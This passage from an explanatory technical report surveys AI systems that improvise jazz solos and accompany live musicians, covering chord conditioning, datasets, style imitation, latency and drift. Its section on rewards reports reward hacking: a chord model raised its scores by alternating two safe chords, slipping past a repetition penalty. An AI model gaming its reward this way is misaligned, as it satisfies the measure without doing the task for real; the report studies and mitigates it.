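| B flat | 20% | 5% | 1% | 9% |

The phrase climbs in thirds, so continuing the pattern would give E. From the phrase alone, B and B flat are equally likely, because D, F, A and C belong both to C major, which has a B, and to F major, which has a B flat. The G7 symbol settles the choice between them in favor of B, because the chord consists of G, B, D and F. The pianist has also been holding C, the seventh of Dm7, and stepping down a semitone to B, the third of G7, is a standard way to connect the two chords. E is outside the chord but sounds good with it, while B flat makes a bluesy clash.

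The same thing happens one bar later. If the solo has reached F, the seventh of G7, it can step down a semitone to E, the third of Cmaj7. A model that has the next chord symbol as well as the current one can make sure it reaches the F in time.

Rhythm works the same way. After a phrase with lengths of 250 and 130 milliseconds, the network gives those lengths a higher probability than 190 milliseconds, which would divide the beat evenly. A model can therefore imitate the last player's rhythm without an explicit rule for doing so.

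A temperature below 1 increases the differences between probabilities, which makes the solo more predictable, while a temperature above 1 reduces them. In *Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning*, Edwards, Maezawa and Dixon (2026) used 0.95, which changes very little. They also kept only the 50 most likely tokens, and of those only the top ones needed to reach 95 percent of the total probability. In the example, B, E and D together reach 95 percent at that temperature, so the program would never play the B flat. This cut-off prevents many wrong notes but also removes some of the rare choices that make a solo surprising.

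### Phrases, chords and the place in the tune

The simplest way to make a solo follow on from the last one is to put the human's notes at the start of the sequence as a prompt and have the model continue from there. In Bradshaw and colleagues' listening tests, Aria's continuations of short prompts were more coherent than those of the Anticipatory Music Transformer, a leading symbolic model, and about as good as those of Suno 3.5, a commercial audio model. Prompting would explain what the newspapers reported about Scott, but so would a much simpler program that stored the soloist's last phrase and varied it. The reports don't contain enough detail to distinguish between the two.

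Chord symbols can go into the sequence as tokens. Wu and Yang (2020) did this in *The Jazz Transformer on the Front Line*, using solos from the Weimar Jazz Database, a collection of hand-checked transcriptions. The solos contained 418 different chords, but 287 of them appeared in fewer than five solos, too few for a network to learn from. So they split each chord into three tokens, for its root, type and bass note. C7 with a G in the bass becomes "C", "7" and "G". Only 71 tokens are needed to cover all 418 chords, and what the network learns about C7 also helps with a rare chord on C.

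Knowing the chords seems to help a model write music. *Chord-conditioned Melody and Bass Generation* (2025) compared several small models that write a melody and a bass line in a simplified classical style, and the one without chord information did worst. The best one wrote the bass line before the melody, as teachers usually tell students to. Jazz has an advantage because the lead sheet gives all the chords of the chorus in advance.

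A model without chord symbols has to work out the harmony from the notes. In *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) tested how well Aria does this on Bach's chorales, which are four-part hymns. They cut off each chorale at a chord that normally leads to the home chord, as a G chord does in C major. In major keys, Aria went on to the home chord 87.5 percent of the time. When the researchers lowered one note by a semitone, like changing the B in the G chord to B flat, the figure fell to 51.4 percent.

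Aria therefore responds strongly to harmony that nobody labelled for it. This could cause trouble in jazz, where a pianist may play a B flat over G7 for colour without meaning to leave the key. Silberschein and colleagues also found that they could control the harmony by adding a suitable set of numbers to the network's later layers. Aria then ended on the minor version of the home chord in 57 percent of cases. A similar method might make a model trained only on notes follow a lead sheet, although changing the chord every bar would be harder than changing the key of one ending.

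The model also benefits from information about its place in the tune. Wu and Yang put a token at the start of every bar and divided the bar into 64 positions, so that position 16 is the second beat. Other tokens marked the beginning and end of each section, such as the opening phrase or the bridge. In a live performance, a program could get this information from its score follower and avoid, for example, starting a long run two beats before the bridge.

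### What there is to learn from

A model learning to play in a band would ideally train on thousands of hours of band recordings with every player's notes, the chords and the bar lines. Each available collection lacks some of this.

Edwards, Dixon and Benetos (2023) collected over 200 hours of solo jazz piano from YouTube for *PiJAMA* and transcribed it by computer. They tested two transcription programs on 22 recordings for which they had other transcriptions. The better program scored 0.908 on a scale where 1 means finding every note to within 50 milliseconds and adding none. Very roughly, one note in eleven was wrong, missing or badly timed, though some of the comparison transcriptions were also imprecise. *Jazz Trio Database* covers piano solos with bass and drums, but it has MIDI notes only for the pianist.

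| Collection | Size | Contents | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar Jazz Database | 456 solos, about 13.5 hours | Single-line solos with beats, chords and sections | Notes of the accompaniment |
| PiJAMA | 2,777 performances, about 219 hours | Solo piano | Beats, chords, sections, other instruments |
| Jazz Trio Database | 44.5 hours | Piano notes, with timing for piano, bass and drums | Pitches of the bass |

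Developers can get round the shortage by training a model on a lot of general piano music, then on a small amount of jazz. PiJAMA tested this approach with the Music Transformer. The model produced disconnected fragments when it was trained on jazz alone. PiJAMA describes the music as more coherent and realistic when the model trained on more than 10,000 hours of piano music before the jazz.

Solo piano also differs from playing in a band because a pianist playing alone usually plays the bass line with the left hand. Scott appeared with a bassist. A model trained only on solo piano would probably play low notes that got in the bassist's way, unless its developers filtered them out or trained it further on trio recordings.

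### What makes a pianist recognisable

The study of 20 famous jazz pianists that 유 reported gives some idea of what a model has to learn to play in somebody's style. Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives more detail. Huw Cheston and colleagues used 1,629 performances from two existing collections of solo piano and trio recordings, according to Limelight's *AI reveals the musical fingerprints of jazz's greatest players*.

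It wasn't clear what the most accurate model based its answers on. A second model was only about three percentage points less accurate, at 91.3 percent, and it kept melody, harmony, rhythm and dynamics (loudness) separate, so the researchers could test each one alone. They found that harmony was the best clue and dynamics the worst.

Some of the clues the model found already appear in jazz textbooks, which is good evidence that they are real features of the music. 유 mentions that Bill Evans often played the notes of a seventh chord one at a time from top to bottom, and that Oscar Peterson liked enclosures, which approach a note from both sides, for example by playing D and B before C.

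Rhythm alone can help identify a jazz pianist. An earlier study, *Rhythmic qualities of jazz improvisation predict performer identity and style* (Cheston, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024), describes a model trained only on rhythmic features from 300 recordings of ten pianists. The model identified the right pianist in 59 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent by chance. The most useful features included how closely the pianist synchronised with the rest of the band. A model trained only on solo piano can't learn this because the recordings contain no other players.

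A network can also identify pianists accurately without learning much about how they play. PiJAMA trained a network to identify 30 pianists from 15-second audio excerpts, and it was right 91.4 percent of the time. On albums it had not trained on, accuracy dropped to 26.7 percent, because it had mostly learned to recognise the piano and the recording studio. The accuracy of a network that received only the notes dropped much less, from 55.6 to 50.2 percent. Cheston and colleagues' 2026 study also worked from notes, so this problem probably affected it only slightly.

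The ranking suggests that Aria loses little of a pianist's style by using only 12 levels of loudness. Leaving out the left hand would lose much more, because it usually plays most of the chords. The four categories overlap, though. Evans's typical descending arpeggios, for example, are melodies that also spell out chords.

### Playing in the style of a named pianist

In an October 2026 paper, Edwards and colleagues move from recognising pianists to imitating them. Maezawa works at Yamaha, which also supports a KAIST research center, but no public information connects this model with Scott.

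The researchers chose 12 pianists from PiJAMA whose playing was especially easy to tell apart, including Art Tatum, Erroll Garner and Oscar Peterson. This gave them 779 performances, or about 57 hours. They started with Aria and trained it further on these performances. To tell the network which pianist to imitate, they could have put the name at the start of the sequence, but information there tends to lose influence as the music goes on. They instead gave each pianist a small table of numbers, which the network consults at every token. This technique is called cross-attention:

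x′ = x + g × CrossAttention(x, E)

In this formula, x is the network's internal description of the music so far, and E is the pianist's table, four rows of 1,536 numbers that the network learns during training. The cross-attention step picks out the parts of the table relevant to the current passage, and the learned number g controls how strongly they affect the music. This number starts at 0.1 so that the additions hardly disturb what Aria has already learned. The researchers put this step in the last 8 of the 16 layers. Training took about 18 hours on a single graphics processor.

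The additions seemed almost useless when judged by perplexity, the usual measure, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. A version of Aria trained on the same jazz without the tables had a perplexity of 6.96, compared with 6.82 for the version with them. In this test, the model always predicts the next token of a real performance, so the notes Tatum has just played already indicate that the next one should sound like Tatum.

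The difference appeared when the models had to continue on their own. Edwards and colleagues gave them about 85 notes by one of the pianists and let them generate well over a thousand more. They then used a separate program, which identified the pianist correctly in 98.8 percent of real performances, to judge short stretches of the generated music.

| Model | Perplexity | Stretches attributed to the right pianist |
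|---|---|---|
| Original Aria | 11.41 | 25% |
| Trained further on jazz | 6.96 | 37% |
| Trained further, with pianist tables | 6.82 | 70% |

Switching off the tables in the third model brought it back to the level of the second, so the improvement came from the tables, not the larger network. Results varied widely between pianists, from 96 percent for Hank Jones and Dick Hyman to 29 percent for Cedar Walton. The amount of training data doesn't explain this, because the result for Dave McKenna was only 49 percent with nearly twice as much data as for Jones.

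Another test is relevant to a machine that takes over from a human. The researchers prompted the model with about 170 notes by one pianist and asked for the style of another. As the music continued, the judging program's attributions to the first pianist fell from 40 to 27 percent, while those to the second rose from 15 to 24 percent. The two became about equal after some 500 notes. At PiJAMA's average of nearly nine notes a second, that takes almost a minute, longer than a chorus of "Take the 'A' Train" at 160 beats a minute. In a one-chorus solo, the previous player's phrases would probably influence the machine more than the style its developers had chosen.

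Edwards and colleagues also trained a new program to recognise the 12 pianists using only generated music. It then identified 95 percent of real performances correctly, so the generated music must contain much of what distinguishes these pianists from one another. But only computer programs evaluated the music, and there was no listening test. A program can recognise Tatum by his fast runs over five octaves even if the result sounds clumsy to a person. The researchers call a human listening study the most important next step. Their model also cannot take a lead sheet as input. It can improvise somewhat like Oscar Peterson, but users cannot make it do so over the chords of a particular tune. Scott had to do that if it soloed with a band.

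### Copying

A machine could also produce a convincing solo by repeating one from its training data. Older methods did this by design. Markov models choose each note by looking up what followed the last few notes in the data. Ji, Luo and Yang (2020) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* that these models can only produce short sequences that the data already contain. Transformers can produce new sequences, but they can also memorise music that appears often in their training data.

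Bradshaw and colleagues reduced this risk by removing duplicates. For composers with more than 250 labelled files, they kept at most ten recordings of each piece. Edwards and colleagues checked the output instead. Fewer than 5 percent of the six-note sequences in the generated music also occurred in the training data, as did about 1 percent or less of the ten-note sequences. They also compared eight-second passages with their closest matches in the training data. The generated passages had an average similarity score of 0.20, lower than the 0.32 for real performances left out of the training data.

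This is fairly strong evidence against wholesale copying. Some overlap is normal in jazz, since players learn short phrases, known as licks, from each other's records and reuse them in their solos. Imitating a living pianist's overall style raises a different problem, even if every phrase is new. Edwards and colleagues mention that AI music in the style of living artists has appeared on streaming services without the artists' consent, and they ask later researchers to consider the interests of the musicians whose styles they model.

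### Keeping a solo together

The most persistent weakness of these models has been form. Wu and Yang's Jazz Transformer of 2020 learned from 409 solos and generated melodies and chords together. In a blind test, 59 listeners rated its pieces below real ones for overall quality, memorability, structure and richness. Wu and Yang then tried to measure what was wrong by comparing 50 generated 32-bar pieces with the real solos, scoring from 0 to 1 how strongly each piece repeats itself over different lengths of time.

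| Measure | Jazz Transformer | Real solos |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition over 3–8 seconds | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Repetition over 8–15 seconds | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Repetition over more than 15 seconds | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Different three-chord sequences | 72.6% | 40.4% |

The model could repeat a short idea but hardly anything longer than eight seconds, or about five bars at 160 beats a minute. Its chords also repeated less than those in a real tune, where the same groups of three chords keep coming back. Most of the model's groups were new. Marking the phrases and sections in the training data helped, mainly over short periods.

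Three years later, short passages sounded much better, but form was still a problem. The samples from PiJAMA's creators had stable harmony and familiar jazz phrases, yet nearly all of them sounded like random sections of improvisation. The researchers compared them to a professional pianist "noodling" at the keyboard.

Since then, models have become much larger. The Jazz Transformer had 41 million internal numbers and processed 512 tokens at a time, with a memory of the previous stretch. Aria has about 16 times as many internal numbers and processes 8,192 tokens at once, enough for about 2,700 notes. For *Generating Piano Music with Transformers* (2025), Lehmkuhl, Ilyés-Kun and colleagues trained a model with 950 million internal numbers on 80,000 MIDI files of many genres, and listeners often took its output for human compositions. These results show that piano models now sound convincing,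 but the results are not specific to jazz, and a piece can sound human without keeping to a 32-bar form.

Scott had an easier task than the Jazz Transformer because the lead sheet and the rest of the band supplied the chords and the form, and the solo only had to fit them. At PiJAMA's average rate, a 48-second chorus contains a little over 400 notes, or about 1,300 tokens, so a model like Aria could take in the human's whole solo and several choruses of its own. It would still have to develop musical ideas, for example by bringing back a phrase from the first eight bars in the last eight, and none of these studies measured how well a model does this over a given chord sequence.

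Making the model stop is easier. In Aria's final stage of training, the researchers put a special token about 100 tokens before the end of each piece. When a user inserts the same token during generation, the model starts to bring the music to an end. A hundred tokens are about 33 notes, or roughly two and a half bars at 160 beats a minute. A program tracking the chorus could therefore insert the token near the start of bar 30 and hand the solo back around the end of bar 32.

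## How a machine accompanies a player whose next note it has not heard

DeepPocket, the accompanist, had to choose each note before hearing the chord it should fit, whereas Scott could wait for a solo to end before playing. According to 김, DeepPocket kept up with the pianists throughout eight pieces without a prepared backing.

KAIST hasn't explained how DeepPocket did this, but six papers from 2025 and 2026 address the same problem, three with notes and three with sound.

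### Predicting the next chord

Let x be everything the pianist plays and y the whole accompaniment, with xₜ and yₜ for what each of them plays at moment t. Software that adds an accompaniment to a finished recording can use all of x for every choice:

p(y | x) = the product over all t of p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If the pianist plays a surprising chord in bar 9, the software can prepare for it in bar 8. A live accompanist has to work with much less:

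p(yₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The machine can't use even xₜ, what the player plays at time t, because the two play at the same moment. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes this as a causality constraint, and a model that satisfies it is a causal model.

This constraint can make even a perfectly trained model choose the wrong note more than half the time. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a pianist has just played a bar of Dm7, and that in similar tunes the next chord is G7 in 60 percent of cases, still Dm7 in 25 percent, and D flat 7, a common jazz substitute for G7, in 15 percent. Suppose also that the bassists in the training recordings always play the root, the note that gives the chord its name. Given the finished recording, software can play the correct root every time. A live model that has learned the same recordings perfectly will play G 60 percent of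 the time, D 25 percent and D flat 15 percent. But it chooses independently of what the pianist is about to play, so the two agree in only 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5 percent of cases.

A bassist who always played G here would be right 60 percent of the time. Even the mistakes wouldn't sound bad, because G under a Dm7 or a D flat 7 is an ordinary jazz sound. A live accompanist therefore benefits from choosing safe notes, and the one that imitates recordings most faithfully isn't the best. But too many safe notes make the music dull, which is a real problem for trained models.

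A lead sheet would change the numbers a lot. If it shows G7 in the next bar, the three probabilities might be 95, 4 and 1 percent, and even the imitating model would match the pianist's chord 90 percent of the time. So it matters whether anyone gave DeepPocket the chords in advance.

### How early the machine has to commit

The machine also has to predict further ahead than the next note, because its reply takes time to calculate and play. The distance in beats is

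beats ahead = total delay in seconds × beats per minute / 60

| Tempo | Length of a beat | 100 ms delay | 200 ms delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 500 ms | 0.20 beats | 0.40 beats | 0.80 beats |
| 160 | 375 ms | 0.27 beats | 0.53 beats | 1.07 beats |
| 200 | 300 ms | 0.33 beats | 0.67 beats | 1.33 beats |

With a total delay of 200 milliseconds, the machine has to commit to its next bass note 60 percent of the way through the current beat at 120 beats a minute, and a third of the way through at 200. The off-beat note in swing rhythm comes about two-thirds of the way through the beat, which is too late at both tempos to affect the bass note that follows it.

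If the notes arrive from a keyboard as MIDI, the accompanist has nearly all of the 200 milliseconds to calculate and play its reply. If they come through a microphone, the transcription program that Kwon and colleagues built at KAIST would take 320 milliseconds, or 0.85 of a beat at 160 beats a minute, before the accompanist could start.

Most systems generate a chunk of several notes, or a short stretch of sound, in each calculation. The musicians hear one chunk while the computer works on the next. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment*, give two conditions for this to work:

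lead time ≥ total delay + safety margin

time to generate a chunk ≤ length of the chunk

Longer chunks make the second condition easier to meet but make the accompaniment slower to react. With a lead time of 0.2 seconds and one-second chunks, the end of each chunk is based on playing that is 1.2 seconds old, or 3.2 beats at 160 beats a minute. With chunks of a tenth of a second, the playing is 0.3 seconds old, or 0.8 beats.

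### Notes on a grid, with spares

*Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamMUSE, a system that accompanies a melody played on a MIDI instrument. It divides the music into ticks of a quarter of a beat, which last 125 milliseconds at 120 beats a minute. Every few ticks, the performer's computer sends the latest melody notes to a model, usually on another computer. The model returns several ticks of accompaniment, and the performer's computer plays each one when it is due. Each tick of accompaniment depends on the melody before it, so to generate several ticks ahead, the model also has to predict the melody, which the system then discards.

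Suppose the computer requests five ticks of music every two ticks, and each reply takes one and a half ticks to arrive. The first two ticks of music arrive too late to use. The computer plays the next two and keeps the fifth as a spare to fill the gap if the next reply is late. Otherwise, notes from the next reply replace the spare.

Zheng and colleagues derive two rules for choosing these settings. R is the time that a reply takes, in ticks and rounded up, with an allowance large enough to cover 95 percent of replies:

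interval between requests ≥ R

ticks per request ≥ interval + R

Together, they mean that each request has to cover at least 2R ticks. If a reply takes 200 milliseconds, R is 2 at 120 beats a minute, so the system could request four ticks every two ticks. At 200 beats a minute, a tick lasts only 75 milliseconds, so R rises to 3 and the system has to request six ticks. Longer requests take longer to calculate, which can raise R again, so fewer settings work at fast tempos. As the tempo rose from 90 beats a minute, the number of workable settings fell to 71 percent of the original number when everything ran on one computer, and to 30 percent with a remote server.

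Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 64 pieces at 120 beats a minute, and the table gives some of the results. The fourth column is the share of ticks for which the system had music ready. The last is the share of the melody's duration during which at least one accompanying note formed a consonant interval with the melody, such as a third or a fifth.

| Set-up | Ticks between requests | Ticks per request | Music ready | Consonant |
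|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1 | 3 | 99.5% | 82% |
| One computer | 7 | 15 | 86.3% | 66% |
| Local wireless network | 2 | 5 | 95.4% | 74% |
| Remote server | 1 | 3 | 1.2% | 2% |
| Remote server | 4 | 15 | 98.9% | 79% |
| No time limit | – | – | – | 83% |

Frequent, short requests worked best when replies were fast. With a remote server, the same setting produced almost no music, because nearly all the replies arrived after their notes were due. The best live setting produced music about as consonant as the model did without a time limit. But on a measure that compares statistical features of generated and real pieces, every live version was at least three times as far from real music as the version without a time limit. The test used stored pop melodies, which don't respond to the accompaniment as a jazz pianist would.

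*ReaLJam* handles delay in a similar way. A person plays a melody, and the model plans chords for the next four beats. The web page shows the chords falling towards a picture of a keyboard. The nearest chords are committed, which means the model can no longer change them. It revises the others with every reply. Most replies arrived within 100 milliseconds, a quarter of a beat at 150 beats a minute. When the researchers set the committed period to zero, the chords often changed in rapid, unnatural ways. A committed period of four beats made them steadier, but slower to adapt to the melody.

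Both systems use a grid with a fixed tempo. ReaLJam's users set the tempo before they start and can switch on a metronome. The Korea Times reports that DeepPocket adjusted to the performers' tempo, so it probably had a beat tracker that kept changing the spacing of the grid. Such a system may have to choose the pitch of a bass note 200 milliseconds ahead, but if it stores the note's position in beats, it can correct the timing until just before the note sounds. It can therefore follow a gradual slowdown better than a sudden change of chord.

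### Why the accompaniment drifts

A causal model can learn from ordinary recordings. During training, the researchers simply hide the current and later notes of the melody. The usual method, called teacher forcing, also supplies the correct accompaniment up to that point and asks only for the next note. On stage, no correct accompaniment exists, so the model has to continue from its own earlier output:

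training: p(yₜ | melody so far, correct accompaniment so far)

performance: p(yₜ | melody so far, the model's own accompaniment so far)

Suppose the model makes a mistake in 1 percent of ticks. A 32-bar chorus has 512 ticks, so the chance of getting through it without a mistake is 0.99⁵¹², or 0.6 percent, and the average is about five mistakes. A human bassist also makes mistakes but recovers within a beat or so. The model was trained on recordings of polished performances, which contain hardly any wrong notes followed by recoveries. After its first mistake, it has to continue music unlike its training data, which makes a second mistake more likely. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and the gradual decline it causes is called drift.

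*ReaLJam* compared a model trained only in this way with versions that had further training. The first model's chords were mostly coherent for a while, then became erratic, with long silences. Six experienced musicians compared it with the main version for interest, adaptation, control and enjoyment. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the first model scored −0.58. None of the six chose it for their last performance, when they could use any settings.

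The spare notes in StreamMUSE can make drift worse. When a reply comes late, the performer's computer plays a spare, but the other computer has already stored the newer note in its record of the piece, so the model continues from a note that was never played. Jazz pianists constantly place notes slightly off the grid, and Zheng and colleagues report that such notes also cause problems. They also report that a single timing error can lead to a series of others.

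### Rewards, and how models exploit them

Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce drift. The model accompanies thousands of recorded melodies and receives a score for each complete attempt, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. The model continues from its own output during these attempts, so it also practises recovering from its mistakes. Because the score depends on how well the two parts fit, the model can learn to play the safe G instead of copying the proportions in the recordings.

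ReaLJam's main version learned in this way, after initial training on about 30,000 excerpts from pop songs. The six musicians rated the sessions on a scale from 1 to 5 when the system was working at its best. Their average scores were 4.3 for enjoyment, 3.5 for musical interest, and 2.7 each for control and for how well the chords adapted to the melody. One complained that the model's playing reflected little or none of the song's structure, and another that it showed no tendency to resolve on bar 8. This would be a serious weakness in a 32-bar jazz tune, where the harmony comes to rest at predictable places.

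The model also had difficulty at the start of a piece, where its first chord almost always clashed with the melody because it had no earlier music to analyse. Its first chord almost always fitted when it analysed the first eight beats of the melody before playing.

A score is only a rough measure of good music, and a model can raise it without playing well. This is called reward hacking. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a successor to ReaLJam's model. The scores came mainly from other neural networks, which had learned to distinguish real pairs of melodies and chords from random ones. The model got high scores by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. One musician said that the harmony was fine but that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

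The researchers had already added a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords avoids it. Another standard safeguard, which penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, didn't prevent the problem either.

Their solution was a second network called a discriminator, which learns to tell the model's chord sequences from real ones. If D is the probability that the discriminator gives to a sequence being real, the model earns an additional reward of

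−log(1 − D)

A chord sequence that the discriminator rates as 10 percent likely to be real gets a reward of 0.11, while one rated at 90 percent gets 2.30. The discriminator receives only the chords, and a separate reward measures how well they fit the melody, so the model has to satisfy both. Alternating between two chords may fit the melody but get little reward from the discriminator, because real songs rarely do this. A realistic chord sequence that ignores the melody loses the reward for fit.

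The discriminator has to learn at about the same speed as the model. If it becomes too good, every sequence gets almost no reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the model during the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when the model's recent rewards averaged more than 1.0.

Twelve experienced musicians tried three versions without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. The version with the discriminator received the highest average ratings for fit, speed of adaptation and control. Its lead over the older reinforcement-learning model was statistically significant for speed and control but not for fit.

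That comparison isn't quite fair, because the older model had learned from one collection of songs and the new one from three. In a cleaner test of two versions that differed only in the discriminator, the discriminator increased the variety of chords without worsening their fit with the melody. But this test used simulated players, and simulations can mislead. The model without reinforcement learning seemed to perform best with a simulated partner, but it lost that advantage with people.

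Wu and colleagues also measured fit as the share of time the melody note belonged to the current chord. This measure suits the pop and folk songs in their data better than jazz. An E over a G7 chord sounds good to a jazz musician, but it would lower the accompanist's score.

### Generating sound instead of notes

An accompanist can also take in sound from a microphone and produce sound directly. It then needs no transcription or separate electronic instrument, and it can respond to things that MIDI leaves out, such as a singer's tone. But it has to process much more data. ReaLJam's model handles about 21 tokens a second at 160 beats a minute, one for the melody and one for the chord in each tick. The model in *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* divides the sound into 50 frames a second and needs four codes for each frame of the accompaniment, or 200 codes a second.

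In this streaming study, Wu and colleagues measured how much having to predict ahead harms the result. They used Slakh2100, 145 hours of multi-instrument music synthesised from MIDI. Each model had to add one instrument to a mixture of others. Some models had to generate sound up to four seconds before the matching input arrived, while others received up to four seconds of later input, which is impossible on stage. A separate program rated how well the new part fitted the mixture. The last column places each score on a scale from random pairs of parts (0 percent) to real ones (100 percent).

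| Input available to the model | Score | Position between random and real |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 47.94 | 0% |
| Up to 1 s before the sound it generates | 50.25 | 17% |
| Up to 0.2 s before | 50.46 | 19% |
| Up to 0.1 s before | 50.78 | 21% |
| Up to the same moment | 52.26 | 32% |
| 0.1 s beyond | 55.02 | 53% |
| 1 s beyond | 55.60 | 57% |
| Best model with the whole recording | 60.41 | 94% |
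| Real accompaniment | 61.27 | 100% |

The first tenth of a second of later input made more difference than the next nine tenths. Models that had to work ahead, as any live system must, scored only a little better than random pairs. When the researchers gave the models the wrong song as input, the scores of those working 0.2 seconds or more ahead didn't change, so these models made almost no use of what the other musicians played.

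Teacher forcing probably explains much of this. During training, the model was given what the real bassist or pianist had just played with the band. That contained plenty of information about the harmony and the beat, so the model could predict the next moment from it without using the mixture. On stage, the model is given its own previous guesses, which contain no such information.

In a listening test with 24 people, a model working one second ahead won fewer comparisons than random pairs, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Models that had to work ahead also did worse with longer chunks. Wu and colleagues conclude that training a model to imitate good recordings is not enough for live accompaniment.

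*LiveBand* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead of giving the model later input. At each step, the model receives the other musicians' sound so far and random numbers, but not its own earlier output. It keeps the music continuous by using its internal calculations from previous steps. Training conditions therefore match those on stage, and the model can't rely on a correct accompaniment that won't exist there.

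LiveBand also uses a discriminator, but this one receives both the accompaniment and the other instruments, and scores about 12 seconds at a time. Ordinary training compares each moment with the recording and penalises a bass note that comes slightly late, even if the player then catches up. Because the discriminator scores the whole passage, it can accept the late note, as an audience would.

The results were much better. The scores below use the same measure of fit but different test mixtures, so the two tables aren't directly comparable. Beat alignment runs from 0 to 1.

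| Model | Lead over the input | Fit | Beat alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming model | None | 59.74 | 0.30 |
| Streaming model | 1 s | 54.37 | 0.19 |
| LiveBand | None | 65.22 | 0.65 |
| LiveBand | 0.1 s | 65.11 | 0.64 |
| LiveBand | 1 s | 64.30 | 0.60 |
| Real accompaniment | – | 65.18 | 0.60 |

Even when generating one second ahead, LiveBand did better than the earlier model with no lead. It also matched or slightly exceeded real accompaniments on both measures, but this result reflects how the measures work more than the quality of the music. Both measures give higher scores to accompaniments that stay close to the other instruments, whereas a human player sometimes deliberately plays against them. None of the tests directly measured whether LiveBand had found its own version of the two safe chords.

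People could still tell LiveBand from a human part. In 19 completed listening tests, it averaged 3.4 out of 5 for how well it fitted the other instruments, compared with 2.2 for the earlier model and 4.1 for real accompaniments. For sound quality, it averaged 2.6, compared with 3.9 for the real ones. The fit didn't get worse between the first ten seconds and the next ten, which is good evidence against rapid drift, but 20 seconds is less than half a chorus at 160 beats a minute.

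LiveBand generates sound in 93-millisecond pieces and must calculate each one in that time. On an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers, Pasini and colleagues measured an average of 44 milliseconds per piece after optimising the software. The median was 30 milliseconds, so some pieces must have taken much longer than others, and a single piece over the limit could leave a gap in the music. The remaining time also has to cover delays from the microphone, sound card and loudspeaker.

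In *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance*, Karchkhadze and Dubnov (2026) connected a slower type of model to Max/MSP, a program many musicians already use to build live music systems. Their diffusion model, which runs on a server, starts with random noise and turns it into music over several passes. It uses a six-second window and generates bass, drums, guitar or piano in 1.5-second steps, each one step ahead. A change in the musician's playing can therefore affect the accompaniment only after 1.5 to 3 seconds, which is one to two bars at 160 beats a minute.

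The researchers trained a second model to produce nearly the same result in two passes as the first did in ten. With the musician's computer in San Diego and the server in Paris, this cut the generating time from 480 to 88 milliseconds. Sending the sound to Paris and back took another 377 milliseconds. The full cycle took 589 milliseconds, so the second model could also have worked with steps of 0.75 seconds. The first model's cycle took 889 milliseconds at that step length, which was too long.

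A fast computer can reply on time, but speed didn't solve the musical problem. When the models had to generate ahead, their parts fit the other instruments less well and the beats lined up much worse. The faster model's beat alignment was close to that of random pairs. Karchkhadze and Dubnov had trained their models to work ahead, but with the recordings as the target at every step, so their result is consistent with LiveBand's explanation. Making the reply fit seems to require a different training method.

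### Which kind of system DeepPocket resembles

The six papers differ in what their systems take in and produce, and in whether musicians played with them in a formal study.

| Source | Input and output | Lead over the player | Musicians in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReaLJam* | Melody notes to chords | Up to 4 beats | 6 |
| Wu and colleagues (adversarial training) | Melody notes to chords | Fixed look-ahead | 12 |
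| Zheng and colleagues | Melody notes to accompaniment notes | A few ticks | None |
| Wu and colleagues (streaming) | Sound to sound | 0 to 4 s | None |
| Pasini and colleagues | Sound to sound | 0 to 1 s | None |
| Karchkhadze and Dubnov | Sound to sound | 0.75 or 1.5 s | None |

The newspaper accounts of DeepPocket fit a symbolic system better. Both 김 and The Korea Times say the software analysed the notes, rhythm and speed of the human playing, which are exactly what a symbolic model works with. All eight pieces that 김 describes had a pianist, and a piano with sensors would have supplied the notes with almost no delay. Bass and drums are also easy to produce from MIDI with recorded samples, without the poor sound quality that listeners noticed in LiveBand.

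None of this proves that DeepPocket is symbolic. A journalist might describe an audio model in the same words, since notes and rhythm are what a listener hears in a piano performance. The Korea Times also mentions guitarists, whose sound an audio model could have used directly, whereas a symbolic model would have needed transcription or a special pickup. DeepPocket could also have taken sound as input and produced notes as output.

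The reports fit less well with some of the published systems' limitations. None of the six papers tested its system on jazz played as freely in tempo as a live trio plays it, and the systems that musicians tried produced chords, not a bass line and drums. If DeepPocket followed changes of tempo and harmony through eight pieces without a lead sheet, it did something harder than any of these studies has demonstrated. Having the chords and a starting tempo would have made the task much closer to what they have shown.

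A recording of one set could settle part of this. If the pianist always played the first few bars alone, DeepPocket probably needed them to find the key and the tempo. If a pianist stopped without warning, the time DeepPocket kept playing would indicate how far ahead it worked. A system with a lead of 200 milliseconds would play one more bass note at most, while one that generated sound in steps of 1.5 seconds could keep playing for a bar or two.

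## How the notes reach the audience: a self-playing piano and an animated pianist

The computer output Scott's solos as lists of notes, which the Disklavier played and an animation program turned into a pianist's movements. According to The Korea Times, the show laid this augmented-reality figure over live camera footage, using movement data from technology that simulates a pianist's hands. Even when Scott generated a note in time, the piano could play it late, or play it on time while the figure's finger missed the key.

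### From a command to a hammer stroke

A piano key travels less than a centimetre. As Fioretti, Bergamino and colleagues explain in *Comparing Acoustic and Digital Piano Actions* (2025), the key lifts a lever assembly in which a small part called the jack pushes the hammer upwards. Just before the hammer reaches the string, the jack slips away and the hammer flies the rest of the distance. The hammer's speed determines how loud the note is.

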